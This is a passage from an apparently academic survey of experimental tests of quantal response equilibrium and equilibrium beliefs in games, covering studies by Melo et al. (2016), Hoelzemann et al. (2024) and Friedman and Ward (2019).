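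Players' beliefs about each other can be wrong even when their choices are sensible given those beliefs. Newspapers ran a contest in which readers chose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to two thirds of the average won. If everyone wants to win, the only equilibrium is for all to choose zero. Some readers worked this out but chose a higher number because they correctly expected others not to choose zero. They responded sensibly to what other people did, even though the group was not in equilibrium.

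Weibull proposed that experimenters ask subjects to rank the possible outcomes, tell them one another's rankings, and then check whether anyone wants to change theirs. Subjects may misreport their preferences if they expect to play each other afterwards. Experimenters can avoid this by having each subject play against computer programs that act on the other subjects' stated preferences. Revealed preference tests don't rely on stated rankings, but they use choices from smaller games, which may reflect preferences that change with the game.

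### Experiments with noisy play

Two laboratory experiments have tested quantal response equilibrium without assuming a particular form for the errors. Both changed the payoffs between games instead of removing actions, so they are not direct tests of Sprumont's conditions.

In *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2016) had 96 students at the University of California, Irvine, play card-matching games similar to matching pennies, but with three actions for each player. The four versions of the game differed only in the row player's payoffs. Each session used two or all four versions, with 10 or 20 rounds of each in a sequence. Students played both roles and were randomly rematched with opponents every round.

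The test assumes that the errors have the same distribution in every version and that the students care only about their average earnings. Between any two versions, each player's choices must then shift on average towards the actions whose expected payoffs rose. In symbols, if uⱼ and pⱼ are the expected payoff and probability of action j in one version, and u′ⱼ and p′ⱼ are those in another, then

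Σⱼ (u′ⱼ − uⱼ)(p′ⱼ − pⱼ) ≥ 0.

Further conditions apply to cycles of three or four versions, much as congruence extends the weak axiom to chains of comparisons. With four versions and two roles, there are 40 conditions in all.

The data rejected quantal response equilibrium for the students as a group. The measure of violations was 68.2, and anything above 30.0 was significant at the 5 percent level. All the significant violations came from the row players. Allowing for risk aversion did not change the group results. When students were tested one at a time, 67 of the 96 passed. This is weak support for the theory, because the average student violated 42 percent of the conditions, and many of these violations were too small to distinguish from chance. Students who saw only two versions also faced just one comparison in each role. Melo and colleagues stress that a pass shows only that some quantal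 response equilibrium could fit the data.

Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024), in *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, relaxed the assumptions about preferences too. Each participant's utility could be any continuous function that increases with their own earnings, and the errors could have almost any distribution, as long as both stayed the same across games. Their experiment had 50 participants in each role of a matching pennies game, and each participant made 200 choices while the payoffs changed.

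Under the usual assumptions that everyone is risk-neutral and makes errors of the same logit form, the test rejected quantal response behaviour for about 70 percent of participants. The share fell to 30 percent when the test allowed flexible utility and errors. This supports Weibull's point, since the same choices led to very different results under different assumptions. The estimates also showed that participants systematically chose the action at the top of the screen too often.

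A more flexible test might pass more people only because it detects fewer mistakes. Hoelzemann and colleagues checked this with simulated players who made 200 choices each. At the 5 percent level, their individual test wrongly rejected 8 to 13 percent of players who responded correctly to their opponents apart from random errors. It rejected at least 94 percent of players who wrongly thought their opponents reasoned less deeply than they did. The 70 percent pass rate is therefore stronger evidence than the similar rate in the earlier experiment, at least against mistakes of this kind. But both rates concern individual responses, and a group in which everyone responds well to what they expect may still not be in equilibrium.

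Experimenters can ask players what they expect their opponents to do. Melo and colleagues asked some students how likely each of their opponent's actions was. When the test used these answers instead of the opponents' actual choices, it rejected 5 of 59 students as row players and 10 of 61 as column players, about the same proportions as before. The researchers did not pay students for accurate answers, so the answers may be unreliable. Friedman and Ward (2019), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, collected both actions and stated beliefs while systematically varying the payoffs in a family of two-player games, so they could study separately how people form beliefs about their opponents and how they act on those beliefs.
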